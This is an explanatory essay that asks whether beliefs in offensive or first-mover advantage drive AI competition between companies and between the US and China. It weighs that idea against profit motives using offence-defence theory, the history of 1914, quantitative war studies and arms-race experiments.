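# Do beliefs about offensive advantage drive the AI race between companies and states?

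## What the claim says and what would count as evidence for it

The "AI race" is the competition to build more capable artificial intelligence, both among a handful of companies and between the United States and China. People who try to explain its pace often point to the belief that AI will favour whoever attacks, or whoever gets there first, so heavily that coming second would be ruinous. If they are right, this belief leads companies to build faster and check less, and leads governments to arm, to keep technology from each other and perhaps to consider striking first. The explanation can fail in more than one way. People may hold the belief even though it is false, or they may sincerely hold it but act as they would have without it.

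Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, reasoned in roughly this way in September 2025. He accepted that Meta might misspend a couple of hundred billion of the $600 billion it had committed to data centres and other infrastructure in the United States, but said that "the risk is higher on the other side" (Fortune, 2025). If superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) proved possible in three years and Meta had built for five, the company would be "out of position" on what he expected to be the most important technology. He held this view while granting that an AI bubble was "quite possible", as Molla reports in *Zuckerberg*.

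He sounds like someone speeding up because he fears being late. Yet he described the technology as the source of new products and "value creation", which is how an executive talks about a market. A year later, in an essay that Fortune (2026) covered, he wrote about power instead, saying that if the other labs led, "the balance of power will favor larger institutions over individuals". His words could reflect a fear of being dominated or a fear of losing customers, and the same ambiguity applies to nearly everyone who talks about the race.

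### Three beliefs that run together

The thought that coming second would be ruinous can rest on at least three different beliefs.

One belief about offensive advantage is that attackers beat defenders. Scholars of war define the offence-defence balance as the amount an attacker must spend to overcome each dollar of a defender's spending. If sixty cents of attack defeats a dollar of defence, the balance is 0.6. Offence has the advantage whenever the balance is below one. This definition doesn't depend on who is attacking, so if AI makes it cheaper to break into computer networks than to secure them, everyone who has the AI gets that advantage.

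A second belief is that the first to reach some capability wins for good, gaining a decisive strategic advantage large enough to dominate all rivals, including those with nuclear weapons. This advantage would be much larger than the first-mover advantage that most technologies bring, which is often a few years of better sales. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this belief the "dominance doctrine" and lays out its steps. AI systems take over AI research, and each advance then speeds up the next, so that even a small lead keeps widening and nobody can catch up. The leader uses this research capacity to develop weapons and defences until it can disarm its opponents at little expense and with little risk. The doctrine also assumes that the leader stays in control of what it has built, which many people doubt.

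The third belief is that the chance to act will soon be gone. In his MIT lecture notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War*, Van Evera calls such chances "windows". A state that expects a fight eventually, and expects to be weaker by then, has a reason to want the fight now.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes the advantage of attackers from the advantage of leaders. The two are easy to confuse because both can end in a successful attack. Let *A* be what a state expects to get from attacking a neighbour, and *D* what it expects to get from defending itself against that neighbour. A technology favours offence if it increases *A* − *D* when both sides own it and use it as well as they can. If only one state has mastered it, that state may do better in both attack and defence, which shifts the balance of power but may not change the offence-defence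 balance.

Fearon uses tanks as an example. The conventional view is that they favoured the attacker in the 1930s, when few military leaders outside Germany understood what tanks could do. It also holds that the defender had the edge on the front between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, where both sides had many tanks. If the conventional view of that front is right, part of what looked like an advantage of attacking in 1940 was Germany's head start in understanding tanks.

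People can hold any one of these beliefs without the others. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report a worry that AI will help states or small groups to invent biological weapons. Someone with that worry expects attackers to beat defenders, but need not expect anyone to lead for long. The danger may be worse if nobody does. They also report a fear that AI could build a missile defence that lets nothing through. Its owner could threaten others without fearing retaliation, so it would gain a decisive strategic advantage from a technology that favours defence.

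People can believe the window is closing without wanting to win anything. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, November 2026) described people in AI safety who wanted regulation but had given up on a policy solution, because they thought AI might be training its own successors as soon as the following summer.

### What each belief gives a reason to do

If attack is easy, the obvious response is to arm. The security dilemma is that what one state does to protect itself makes others less safe, so they arm too. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978), the standard account of how offensive advantage makes this worse, uses the British navy as an example. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that size threatened any other state with a coast, overseas trade or colonies, whatever the British intended.

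Someone who believes that whoever arrives first wins for good has less reason to build up today's weapons than to arrive sooner. That leads to racing, which means developing faster than one otherwise would because of what a rival does or may do, usually with some loss of safety. For example, a company might skip tests to release a model a month earlier, which it would not do if no rival were behind it.

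A state that sees its window closing has a reason to strike while it still can. Such an attack is preventive: the attacker expects the other side to be much stronger later. A pre-emptive attack answers a different fear, that the other side is about to strike. Van Evera counts Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 as pre-emptive and Japan's war on the United States in 1941 as preventive. Applied to AI, a state that sabotaged a rival's data centres years before the rival's systems became dangerous would be acting preventively, whereas a state that did so because it thought a cyberattack was hours away would be pre-empting. Pre-emption goes with the belief in offensive advantage, because moving first gains little if attacks tend to fail. (Van Evera calls the gain from striking or mobilising first a "first-move advantage". It is a different thing from the first-mover advantage of whoever reaches a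 technology first, and the near-identical names don't help.)

Still, people often hold these beliefs together, and not just because they confuse them. In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera argues that easy conquest itself helps to produce first-strike advantages, windows of opportunity and vulnerability, and arms races, which scholars had treated as independent causes of war. Where conquest is easy, a small advantage in forces yields a large gain in territory, so a state that is losing its advantage has more to fear from waiting. A decisive lead has a similar effect. If gaining it would end the contest permanently, whoever is behind must act before the leader gains it or not at all, which gives them a reason to attack rather than just hurry.

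### Who is racing, and toward what

The leading American companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The latest of these in early December 2026 was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *AI #197* by the blogger thezvi. The main Chinese developers are the large technology companies Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and a few start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the American ones across dozens of tests. It also estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, and that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. The two governments can fund their companies, restrain them or cut off the other side's supplies.

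It is less clear whether all of these competitors have the same goal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that a race needs a defined goal, which is why there is no such thing as a "GDP race". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches skilled people at most cognitive tasks.) Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on other kinds of progress, within the limits of their industry and Beijing's policy priorities. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, though it might become so if it concludes that the Americans are.

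### Other reasons to build fast

A company can move very quickly without holding any of the three beliefs. Profit is the most obvious motive, and economists have studied profit-driven races since the 1970s, calling them patent races. A firm seeking a valuable patent can take the cheapest route to the invention if it has no rival, but with a rival it pays extra for speed, because finishing even a week late would leave it with nothing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds its model of AI competition on this tradition. Because firms can race for profit alone, an AI company that speeds up in response to a competitor is racing, but this doesn't show that it believes in a decisive lead.

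The prize for arriving first can be something other than a patent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists market share, the best talent and data, and the power to set industry standards. It also describes pressure from investors, who expect public companies to show progress every quarter. Hashim and colleagues noted that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion.

Prestige gives governments a similar motive. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares the American reaction to a DeepSeek model in January 2025 with the reaction to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. People took each as a sign that the United States was falling behind, although Sputnik was only the size of a beach ball. A government can find falling behind intolerable without having any view about who would win a war.

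Some people want to build advanced AI just to find out whether it can be done. Amadori and colleagues quote the founders of Safe Superintelligence, who describe the company as having "one goal and one product". Others want the benefits. What Amadori and colleagues call the "replacement doctrine" holds that AI greatly speeds up science and economic growth but gives no country the means to prevail over all the others. People who hold this view have good reason to hurry, since delay postpones new medicines. They would have the same reason if they had no rivals, so their haste isn't racing in the sense used above.

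The belief may also be partly a sales pitch. Rendall and colleagues observe that much of the lobbying about a race with China comes from the technology industry, and that groups with an interest in competitive policies have exaggerated foreign threats in the past. They think some of the people involved probably believe what they say, but a company that wants lighter regulation can talk about losing to China whether or not it is worried about that.

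It is therefore risky to argue directly from belief to behaviour. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) comes close to doing so. It finds that key decision-makers in AI appear to believe sincerely in stakes as high as one company gaining a decisive advantage, and uses this as part of the case that first-mover dynamics push research spending above its normal level. That may well be true, but firms in an ordinary patent race would overspend too, so we can't infer from the executives' sincerity which kind of race they are in.

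### How to tell whether a belief is doing the work

What would help is evidence that comes out differently depending on whether the belief matters. There seem to be three kinds.

If a belief drives behaviour, the behaviour should change when the belief does. Jervis makes this kind of comparison between the years before the two world wars. Before 1914, European statesmen had learned from Bismarck's quick, easy victories that attacking was worthwhile. They committed to allies in advance and sharply raised their defence budgets in response to each other's. After the trench warfare of the First World War, Britain and France expected the defender to win, and both relaxed. When war came in 1939, their armies rushed to defensive positions. The contrast is suggestive, but Jervis notes that soldiers had also lost prestige and that governments were under heavy pressure to cut spending. The effect of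 a belief also depends on what its holder wants. Germany, which wanted to overturn the postwar settlement, responded to the supposed strength of defence by looking for ways around it. For AI, the equivalent evidence would be a company or ministry that stopped believing a lasting lead was possible and then slowed down, or spent more time on safety, while its finances stayed much the same.

Evidence can also come from comparing actors who hold different beliefs at the same time. In the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country had a wide enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Russians got the bomb first. The two camps wanted opposite policies, as the theory would predict, but it is hard to rule out that some supporters already wanted the bomb and adopted the belief about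 catastrophe afterwards.

The armies and navies of 1914 offer a cleaner comparison, because the governments and the quarrel were the same and only the branch of the armed forces differed. The armies believed that whoever moved first would gain an insurmountable advantage, and they rushed at each other. Nobody believed this of the navies, because of submarines, mines and coastal fortifications, and each navy prepared to defend itself. The navies were right, so the facts alone could explain their behaviour. But the facts can't explain why the armies attacked, because trenches and machine guns overwhelmingly favoured the defender. False beliefs like the armies' therefore help separate the effect of beliefs from the effect of facts. Van Evera thinks such beliefs are common, since states often perceive first-strike advantages and closing windows of opportunity, while real ones are rare.

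Finally, someone who acts on a belief in offensive advantage should be willing to bear costs that profit alone would not justify. Profit alone could justify Zuckerberg's couple of hundred billion dollars. In an invented example, superintelligence has a one-in-five chance of arriving early, and Meta wastes $200 billion if it doesn't. The expected waste is $160 billion, so the spending is worthwhile if being late would cost the company more than $800 billion. A company could lose that much commercially by missing the largest new market of its time. To pass this test, the spending would have to exceed any plausible commercial loss, or the company would have to turn down money it could safely have earned.

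The test applies to states too. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, has said of the American lead over China that "every month counts", as quoted by 80,000 Hours. A government that fully believed this would presumably give up the revenue from selling advanced chips to its rival. But Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls, and has allowed Nvidia's H200 chips to go to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently adopted a racing posture. Alternatively, some officials may think the sales help to preserve the lead. In that case, the sales would be better evidence of what those officials think follows from the belief than of how strongly they hold it.

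## How a belief in offensive advantage leads states to arm and strike first

Most of the theory of offensive advantage is meant to explain why a government that is content with what it has would build up its forces and perhaps strike first. This is less obvious than why an ambitious government would attack when attacking is easy.

Jervis begins with Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. If every hunter stays at his post, they catch a stag and all eat well. If one runs after a rabbit, he eats a little and the others get nothing. Everyone likes the stag best, so a hunter has no reason to leave unless he suspects that someone else will. If he voices the suspicion, the others start to suspect him. For states, the stag is a world in which everyone disarms, and there is no government above them to enforce disarmament.

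In a stag hunt, the more a hunter would lose if the others deserted him, the less suspicion it takes to make him leave. A starving man will probably go for the rabbit even if he trusts his friends. Jervis thinks this fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else, and that international life is not worse than it is partly because states are less vulnerable than people. After the Napoleonic Wars, the sea protected Britain well enough that it could wait until an aggressor had shown his intentions. Austria had strong neighbours all around it and could not safely wait, so its leaders claimed a right to interfere in other countries' politics.

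In 1903 W. G. Nicholson, writing for the British army, considered whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. He reasoned that Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built one, while Russia would gain an offensive advantage if it alone did. If both built, Britain would have wasted a good deal of money but would still be better off than if only Russia had built. On balance, he favoured building. Jervis noticed that he had left out the case in which neither country built.

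### When arms spending settles down

According to Jervis, how severe the security dilemma is depends mainly on whether offence has the advantage and whether other states can tell defensive arms from offensive ones.

Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), define the offence-defence balance as the cost ratio introduced earlier, where the attacker's aim is to take territory.

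Suppose this ratio is 3 and a rival has forces worth 90. The rival can overcome any defender with less than 30, so a state that spends 30 is safe. The rival is also safe, since the state would need 270 to overcome it. If the rival adds another 30, the state can restore its safety by adding 10, and the rival can offset that 10 by adding a little over 3. Each increase is smaller than the last, so spending levels off.

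If the ratio is instead 0.5, an attacker needs only half of what the defender has. The rival's 90 can overcome anything below 180, so the state needs 180 to be safe. But if the state can also attack with its 180, the rival needs 360, then the state needs 720, and spending never settles. In general, if the ratio is *k*, each side needs at least 1/*k* times what the other has. Both can have that much when *k* is one or more. When *k* is below one, each side would need more than the other, which is impossible.

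In practice, one side would eventually run out of money, find an ally or attack. Governments also differ in how much they will pay for a little extra safety, as Jervis points out, so two that agree about the strength of offence can still have very different budgets. One that accepts some risk, or has pressing needs at home, might stop at 90 even though it believes the ratio is 0.5.

### Four situations

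The rise from 90 to 720 happens only if the state can attack with the forces it bought for defence. If it had spent its 180 on fortifications, the rival could have ignored them and the rise would have stopped there. It therefore matters whether states can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. Jervis combines this question with whether offence or defence has the advantage, which gives four situations.

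| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Arms look alike | Peaceful states arm as aggressors do, and may strike first | Peaceful states arm moderately and alarm each other a little |
| States can tell arms apart | Peaceful states buy defences if they can afford them, and watch for warning signs | Peaceful states buy defences and can largely ignore each other's |

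If offence has the advantage and offensive weapons look like defensive ones, a peaceful state has to arm itself as an aggressor would. In a crisis it may also have to attack, because attacking is the best way to protect what it has. Jervis calls this situation "doubly dangerous". His nuclear example is two countries that aim their missiles at each other's missiles, which are easy to destroy on the ground.

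He thinks most periods in history come closest to the situation where offensive and defensive arms look alike but defence has the advantage. A new army then adds more to its owner's safety than it takes from the neighbours', so the neighbours can respond slowly and with restraint. They may still mistake a frightened state for an aggressive one, because they judge it mainly by how many arms it buys, and if they confront it, it will buy more.

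When states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones but offence has the advantage, a peaceful government can show that it is peaceful by buying only defences. An aggressor has to build offensive forces before attacking, which gives other states some warning. But defence costs more than offence. In the example above, the state has to spend 180 on fortifications to withstand a rival that spends 90 on offensive forces. If it can't afford that, it may buy offensive weapons too, or attack before the rival does.

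In the safest situation, defence has the advantage and defensive weapons are easy to tell from offensive ones. The nuclear example is missile submarines that nobody can find. They can destroy cities in retaliation but are unsuited to hunting other submarines, so each side can build as many as it likes without the other having to respond.

### From easy conquest to war

The cost of arms matters most in peacetime. In a crisis, it is too late to buy more, and a government has to decide whether to attack with the forces it has or wait for the other side to attack. Choosing what to buy and choosing whether to attack are separate problems, but states that find offensive weapons cheap to buy will often find it attractive to use them.

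Van Evera, in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, uses force ratios to show why the temptation to strike first grows as conquest gets easier. Suppose country A has 100 units of force and country B has 200 (the numbers are invented, but the ratios are his). A surprise attack by A destroys three-quarters of B's forces, leaving B with 50, so A goes from half of B's strength to double it. If conquest takes a three-to-one advantage, the attack changes little, because B couldn't have conquered A before it and A still can't conquer B. If conquest takes only a 1.5-to-one advantage, the attack turns A from a country that B could conquer into one that can conquer B. B's generals can make the same calculation, so they have a reason to strike first, and A's generals know that they do.

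The same arithmetic applies to slow changes in strength. If A expects to fall from twice B's strength to half of it over ten years, it will still be safe when conquest takes a three-to-one advantage. When conquest takes only 1.5 to one, A can conquer B now but B will be able to conquer A later, so A has a reason to attack while it is still stronger. Even Bismarck, who compared preventive war to suicide from fear of death, said that no government that thought war inevitable would let the enemy choose when it began.

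Van Evera describes ten ways that easy conquest leads to war, including these two. In another, fear makes states expand. A government that can't defend its current borders wants mountain ranges, buffer territory and secure supplies of raw materials, even if it has no other use for them. Its neighbours resist fiercely because a state can use one easy conquest to make the next, so a small loss may lead to a large one.

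A belief in offensive advantage also makes diplomacy harder. If a small military advantage can lead to conquest, a government can gain a lot by cheating on an agreement, so governments trust each other less and insist on closer inspection. But they also hide more, because losing a military secret could lead to their destruction, and this makes inspection harder. Instead of negotiating, they turn to the fait accompli, acting without warning so that the other side must give way or fight. A few people plan such moves in secret, so critics can't point out mistakes.

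Secrecy also pushes up military spending. A government that can't see what its rival has will plan for the worst. Van Evera regards this as rational, since spending too little could be disastrous while spending too much only wastes money. It is less rational when only the armed forces have the information, because they tend to inflate threats.

States' responses then make conquest even easier. They move money from defence to offence because offence works better. They stand by allies who provoke wars, because losing an ally would be too dangerous, and the allies take more risks as a result. However, countries that want to keep things as they are also help each other sooner, because each knows that a neighbour's defeat could lead to its own. Van Evera thinks the dangers outweigh this benefit.

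A belief that conquest is easy may not make states more warlike. When conquest is easy, a state that goes to war risks total defeat, and Fearon has argued that this could make states more careful. Van Evera finds the logic sound but says that very few policymakers in history have reasoned this way.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small amount of arms is then enough to deter an attack. As offence gets stronger, their welfare falls and then rises again, even though war is likely when offence is very strong. Welfare may recover because states stop paying for defences that no longer deter anybody. If so, arms spending could be highest among governments that think offence is moderately strong, and lower among those that think it is overwhelming.

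### Why a mistaken belief can be enough

Van Evera argues that the perceived advantage of offence affects the risk of war more than the real advantage does, because leaders act on their beliefs and often overestimate the strength of offence. By his count, unprovoked aggressors have overrun a great power only twice since 1789, and both times it was France. Provoked aggressors have done so six times, usually after the victim acted belligerently out of an exaggerated fear for its own safety. On this view, great powers have mostly endangered themselves by trying to escape imagined threats.

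A real advantage in striking first can be harmless for a while if nobody notices it. The nuclear powers had such an advantage in the 1950s, because they relied on bombers and missiles that a surprise attack might have destroyed. Jervis thinks the decade would have been more dangerous if the decision-makers had understood this.

The real balance between offense and defense still helps decide who wins a war, and leaders may learn from the result. But if Van Evera is right, predicting whether a war will begin requires finding out what leaders believe about that balance, which is harder than counting their weapons.

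### Objections

The political scientist Keir Lieber objects that most weapons can be used for both attack and defence. An army can use tanks to invade a country or to drive an invader out, so other states can learn little about its intentions from its tanks. Jervis accepts this for some weapons, such as land-based nuclear missiles, which can retaliate against cities or start a war by destroying the other side's missiles. But a weapon that both sides use can still help attackers more than defenders, so the objection is stronger against the idea that states can tell offensive arms from defensive ones than against the idea of an offence-defence balance.

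States can also restrict attack while allowing defence by limiting how many weapons each side has, even when the weapons, like warships, can do both. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. A Japanese fleet of that size could expect to beat the Americans only close to Japan's home islands.

Jack Levy complained in 1984 that the offence-defence balance has too many meanings to be of much use in theory. The differing definitions used by the writers discussed so far give his complaint some support. Van Evera thinks that conquest is almost never easier than defence, so he calls offence "dominant" when it is merely easier than usual. If an attacker needs 1.5 times the defender's forces, Van Evera might well say that offence dominates, while defence would have the advantage under Glaser and Kaufmann's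 ratio.

Nobody can stop a large nuclear attack, but Jervis treats nuclear weapons as equivalent to a strong defence because the victim can destroy the attacker in return. Van Evera says these weapons gave defence an overwhelming advantage. Van Evera also counts alliances, geography and the popularity of governments as part of the balance. Including these factors makes the balance more useful for judging whether an attack would succeed, but makes it harder to tell what a new technology changes.

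Glaser and Kaufmann respond to this sort of complaint by choosing one definition of the offense-defense balance and explaining how to measure it. That works as long as others use the same definition. The Cato Institute says that the literature became confused about how to measure the balance and about its central variables, and that most cyber security scholars seem unaware of this.

Stephen Biddle argues that the outcome of a battle depends more on how armies use their forces than on which weapons they own. With the same artillery support, soldiers who spread out and keep to cover can take ground where a packed column would be slaughtered. The usual way to deal with this is to measure the balance between offense and defense as if both sides used their forces as well as they could. This keeps the definition clear, but real armies often fall well short of their best.

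In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda used indicators derived from Glaser and Kaufmann to assess Taiwan's drones. They think drones can strengthen Taiwan's defence by wearing down an invader and complicating its logistics. But Taiwan would have to buy them cost-effectively, keep producing them under pressure and adapt its military doctrine. If drones help Taiwan only under those conditions, Biddle has a point that no one could tell who has the advantage from a list of each side's weapons.

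Lieber, Levy and Biddle weaken claims about the real balance more than claims about beliefs, because a government can arm on a belief that is vague or that ignores how armies actually fight. Evidence that governments first want to attack and then come to believe in offence would undermine the claim about beliefs. A government that wants territory has a reason to persuade its generals, its public and itself that the war will be short. A government with a distant ally needs an army that can advance, whether or not it thinks attackers have the advantage. Van Evera himself notes that France needed some offensive capability in 1938 and 1939 to protect Czechoslovakia and Poland. In either case, an observer would find both offensive plans and confident talk about attacking, even though the talk hadn't caused the plans.

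Van Evera's best reply is that the frequency of war in Europe since 1789 rose and fell with leaders' confidence in offence. Other theories explain the aggression of particular countries by their late industrialisation or revolutions, but he knows of none that explains the whole pattern. He admits that some of his evidence about expansionism is sketchy. It would help to find a government that was satisfied with its borders, came to believe that attack was easy, and only then began to arm or strike. Jervis would expect such cases, while someone who thinks that ambition comes first would expect few or none.

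### What carries over to software

This theory came from the study of wars over land. Software takes no territory and costs almost nothing to copy, so some parts of the theory apply to software much better than others.

One can still usefully ask how much a defender must spend to offset a dollar of attack, provided the attacker's goal is something like stealing files or shutting down a power station. But the example with 30 and 90 assumes that every unit of force costs the same. Finding a flaw in a widely used program may be expensive, while exploiting it against the thousandth target is nearly free. Defenders can also copy one repair to every machine that runs the program. The ratio may therefore change with how much both sides spend. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* suggests, using simple models, that growing investment in cyberattacks favours offence at low levels and defence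 at high ones.

The argument about accumulating conquests fits AI less well. Conquering a province makes the winner stronger and the loser weaker. A government that steals a rival's AI model also gets stronger, but the rival keeps its copy. The theft may be alarming, but it doesn't reduce the rival's means of defending itself next time.

The incentive to strike first carries over in part. A cyberattack is unlikely to disarm an enemy who keeps copies of their software elsewhere. But an attack that relies on an unknown flaw stops working once the defender fixes the flaw, so the attacker has a reason to use it soon. Governments with unprotected missiles face similar pressure, because they must use the missiles before the other side destroys them. Data centres and chip factories are expensive and slow to replace, and they cannot be backed up like software, so the older reasoning about striking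 first applies to them with little change.

Software seems to be a case where offensive and defensive arms look alike, since a program that finds flaws can help both to break into a network and to secure it. Jervis also assumed that offensive forces usually take a fair amount of time to build and are hard to disguise, which gives peaceful states warning. But a government can copy a program in minutes and hide it on an ordinary computer. The secrecy, distrust of agreements and worst-case planning that Van Evera describes may therefore apply to software better than any other part of the theory.

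The theory fits companies less well than governments. States face the security dilemma because no higher authority enforces their promises, whereas two American companies can sign contracts and are subject to the same laws. Neither company can seize the other's offices by force. Van Evera nevertheless suggests that the theory might help explain economic competition. He cites Jitsuo Tsuchiyama's idea of a "prosperity dilemma", in which the steps one state takes to become richer make another poorer. A company that expects a rival's progress to ruin it is in much the same position, though it fears finishing second and so has a reason to hurry.

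## Whether such beliefs drove earlier arms races

Scholars built much of the theory of offensive advantage to explain the First World War, then used the same war as their main evidence for it, as Fearon complained in 1997. The theory will therefore fit the usual account of 1914 even if it explains no other case, and if that account is wrong, the theory loses its main evidence.

### Europe before 1914

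Van Evera gave the usual account in a 1984 article. Europe's generals shared a "cult of the offensive". They expected the attacker to win quickly, so a country that mobilised a few days late might lose. This left diplomats little time, because mobilisation was hard to stop once it had begun. In the same year, Jack Snyder asked why so many professional soldiers believed in the offensive when recent wars gave them reason to doubt it. He thought the belief served armies' interests, because an army that plans to attack can ask for more money, longer training and less interference from politicians. French regular officers also distrusted reservists, whom they thought capable of defending a position but not of attacking.

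In 1913 Germany passed a law adding more than 100,000 men to its peacetime army, and France lengthened military service from two years to three. In 1914 Russia adopted a programme that would have given it a much larger army by 1917. Confidence in attack proved badly mistaken once the war began. The French advanced in August 1914, and about 27,000 of their soldiers died in a single day. By the end of the year trenches ran from Switzerland to the North Sea, and for more than three years neither side could break through them.

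Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I and What It Means*, denies that German leaders made this mistake. He argues that they wanted to dominate the continent, had no bold plan for a quick victory, understood what modern war would be like, and did not attack out of fear that their enemies would move first. According to Lieber, newly available evidence strongly suggests that they provoked the war knowing it would almost certainly be long and bloody. Snyder and Lieber (2008) continued the debate in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I*, and historians still disagree about how much weight to give Germany, Austria-Hungary and Serbia in explaining the war.

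If Lieber is right, Germany, the country he holds responsible for the war, did not fight because it believed attack was easy. But his argument leaves room for the fear that Germany would soon lose its chance of winning. The German foreign minister later recalled that in the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him that Russia would be too strong in two or three years and that Germany should fight while it still could. A general can expect a terrible war and still prefer to fight it before his enemy's army has grown. Moltke was roughly right about Russia, so on this reading a largely true belief helped cause the war without any optimism about attacking.

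Alliances explain some of the offensive planning too. Scott Sagan argued in 1986 that Russia needed an army that could attack to protect Serbia, France needed one to help Russia, and Germany needed one to help Austria-Hungary. He also thought the German plan came close to succeeding, and that calling it foolish relies partly on hindsight. The French army is probably the clearest case of a false belief in the offensive. But that belief explains the way France fought more than it explains the outbreak of war, since Germany declared war on France.

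### Counting wars

One way around the trouble with 1914 is to look at many wars. Van Evera's *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* does this with three case studies, covering Europe since 1789, ancient China and the United States since 1789. He concluded that the theory held up well.

Fearon started earlier, in 1648, and found nearly the reverse. He judges that defence has the advantage when evenly matched armies fight for years without a decisive battle, and that offence has it when their wars are short and decisive. By this test, attackers did better between 1815 and 1914 than between 1648 and 1789. Yet Europeans fought more often in the earlier period, and those wars were bloodier on average. Fearon's explanation is that an eighteenth-century king could fight over a border province with little risk to his throne, but after Napoleon, losing a war could mean losing the capital, so even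 greedy governments became careful.

A weakness of Fearon's measure is that it covers only wars that governments chose to fight. If nineteenth-century governments avoided wars that looked likely to drag on, the wars they did fight would make attack look easier than it was. Fearon also accepts that two important facts support the theory. Distance favours the defender, and neighbours fight far more than distant states do. Nuclear weapons also favour the defender, and the great powers have not fought each other since they acquired them.

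Fearon and Van Evera disagree about the nineteenth century mainly because Van Evera counts diplomacy as part of the offence-defence balance. When Britain stood ready to oppose any aggressor, Van Evera treats that as an advantage for defence. Fearon says that nearly all of Van Evera's historical argument rests on such judgements about Britain and Bismarck, and he thinks this comes close to saying that war is rare when states try to avoid it. Fear of attack may also have produced the diplomacy, because European leaders had seen what mass armies could do under Napoleon and may have restrained themselves as a result. If so, offensive technology would coincide with peace even though everyone involved took the technology seriously.

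Later studies used larger data sets and formal tests. Adams (2003), in *Attack and Conquer?*, studied great powers and nuclear states from 1800 to 1997. She found that attack and conquest were both significantly predicted by whether the technology of the time favoured offence, defence or deterrence (where the victim can't stop an attack but can punish it). Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005), in *Offense-Defense Theory*, tested whether the number of wars and lesser military disputes across the whole international system changed when the balance between offence and defence shifted. Their results cast doubt on the theory and supported an important role for other theories of war.

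These findings are easier to reconcile than they look because the studies count different wars. Gortzak and colleagues would count a border war between two weak states, but Adams would not. Adams also treats deterrence separately, so she can attribute the peace among nuclear powers to technology. She may be right, but much else changed in 1945, including the number of great powers. Military technology has changed character only a handful of times since 1800, so two centuries of data contain far fewer independent tests than they appear to, and judging one or two periods differently could change the result.

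Both studies have a more basic limitation as evidence on whether beliefs drive arms races. They use the actual balance, whereas Van Evera himself thinks the perceived balance matters more. If leaders often misjudge the balance, the actual one could be a poor guide to war even if beliefs about it had powerful effects. Fearon makes a related point, that anyone who wants to predict behaviour from perceptions has to look at the doctrines armies actually adopt. The studies also count wars, attacks and disputes rather than arms buildups, so a government could double its army out of fear and keep it that size for thirty years without being counted.

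### Games and surveys

An experimenter can change what people know about a rival while keeping everything else the same, which a historian cannot do. But the participants are usually students and the stakes are small.

*Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) used a game to separate spite from the fear of spite. Two players earn money over many rounds, and either can "deactivate" the other at any time. The victim loses everything earned so far and most of what they would have earned later, and can no longer strike back. Comparing four versions of the game revealed no pure spite but a strong fear of it, and mutual trust reduced hostility considerably. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019), which added weapons to the game, reports that fear led up to 80% of players in the earlier experiment to strike, even though they earned nothing by it.

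In one experiment, 228 students at Monash University in Australia played in pairs for 13 rounds. In most rounds a player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 and could spend AU$1 on a rocket, which the instructions called a "token". A strike cost AU$1.50 and ruined only the other player if the striker had more rockets, but ruined both if they had equal numbers. Two players who cared only about money, and expected the same of each other, would never have bought a rocket or struck.

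| Version | What was different | Pairs in which someone struck | Average spent on rockets per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Both start with none and see each other's stock | 13 of 29 (45%) | AU$7.22 |
| Hidden | Neither sees the other's stock | 3 of 29 (10%) | AU$7.60 |
| Unequal | One starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) | AU$2.43 |
| Unequal with trade | As above, but they can also bargain over AU$7 each round | 7 of 26 (27%) | AU$3.27 |

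In the basic version, one player got ahead in 17 of the 29 pairs. Nine of those players struck as soon as they were one rocket ahead, and four struck later. When the stocks were hidden, 16 pairs became unequal at some point, but no one in those pairs struck. The three strikes in this version were between players with equal stocks, so both were ruined, and one of the attackers said afterwards that it had been a mistake. Not knowing the rival's strength made players afraid to attack, but they did not feel safe enough to stop arming and bought about as many rockets as the others.

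Small leads seem to have been more dangerous than large ones. Of the 21 strikes in the unequal version, 15 came when the players were half a rocket apart, and seven of the nine pairs that stayed at peace kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets. The players chose these gaps themselves, so more peaceful people may simply have ended up with larger ones.

The game shows that fear is enough to make people arm and strike when they have nothing to gain. Fear doesn't explain every strike, since three players in the basic version struck in the last round, when they had nothing left to fear. The game is weaker evidence about offensive advantage, because in every version even the smallest lead guaranteed that a strike would succeed. A direct test would have made a lead less decisive in some games and checked whether people bought fewer rockets. The version with hidden stocks comes closest, because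 players could no longer count on a strike succeeding. Strikes became rarer, as the theory predicts, but spending on rockets did not fall.

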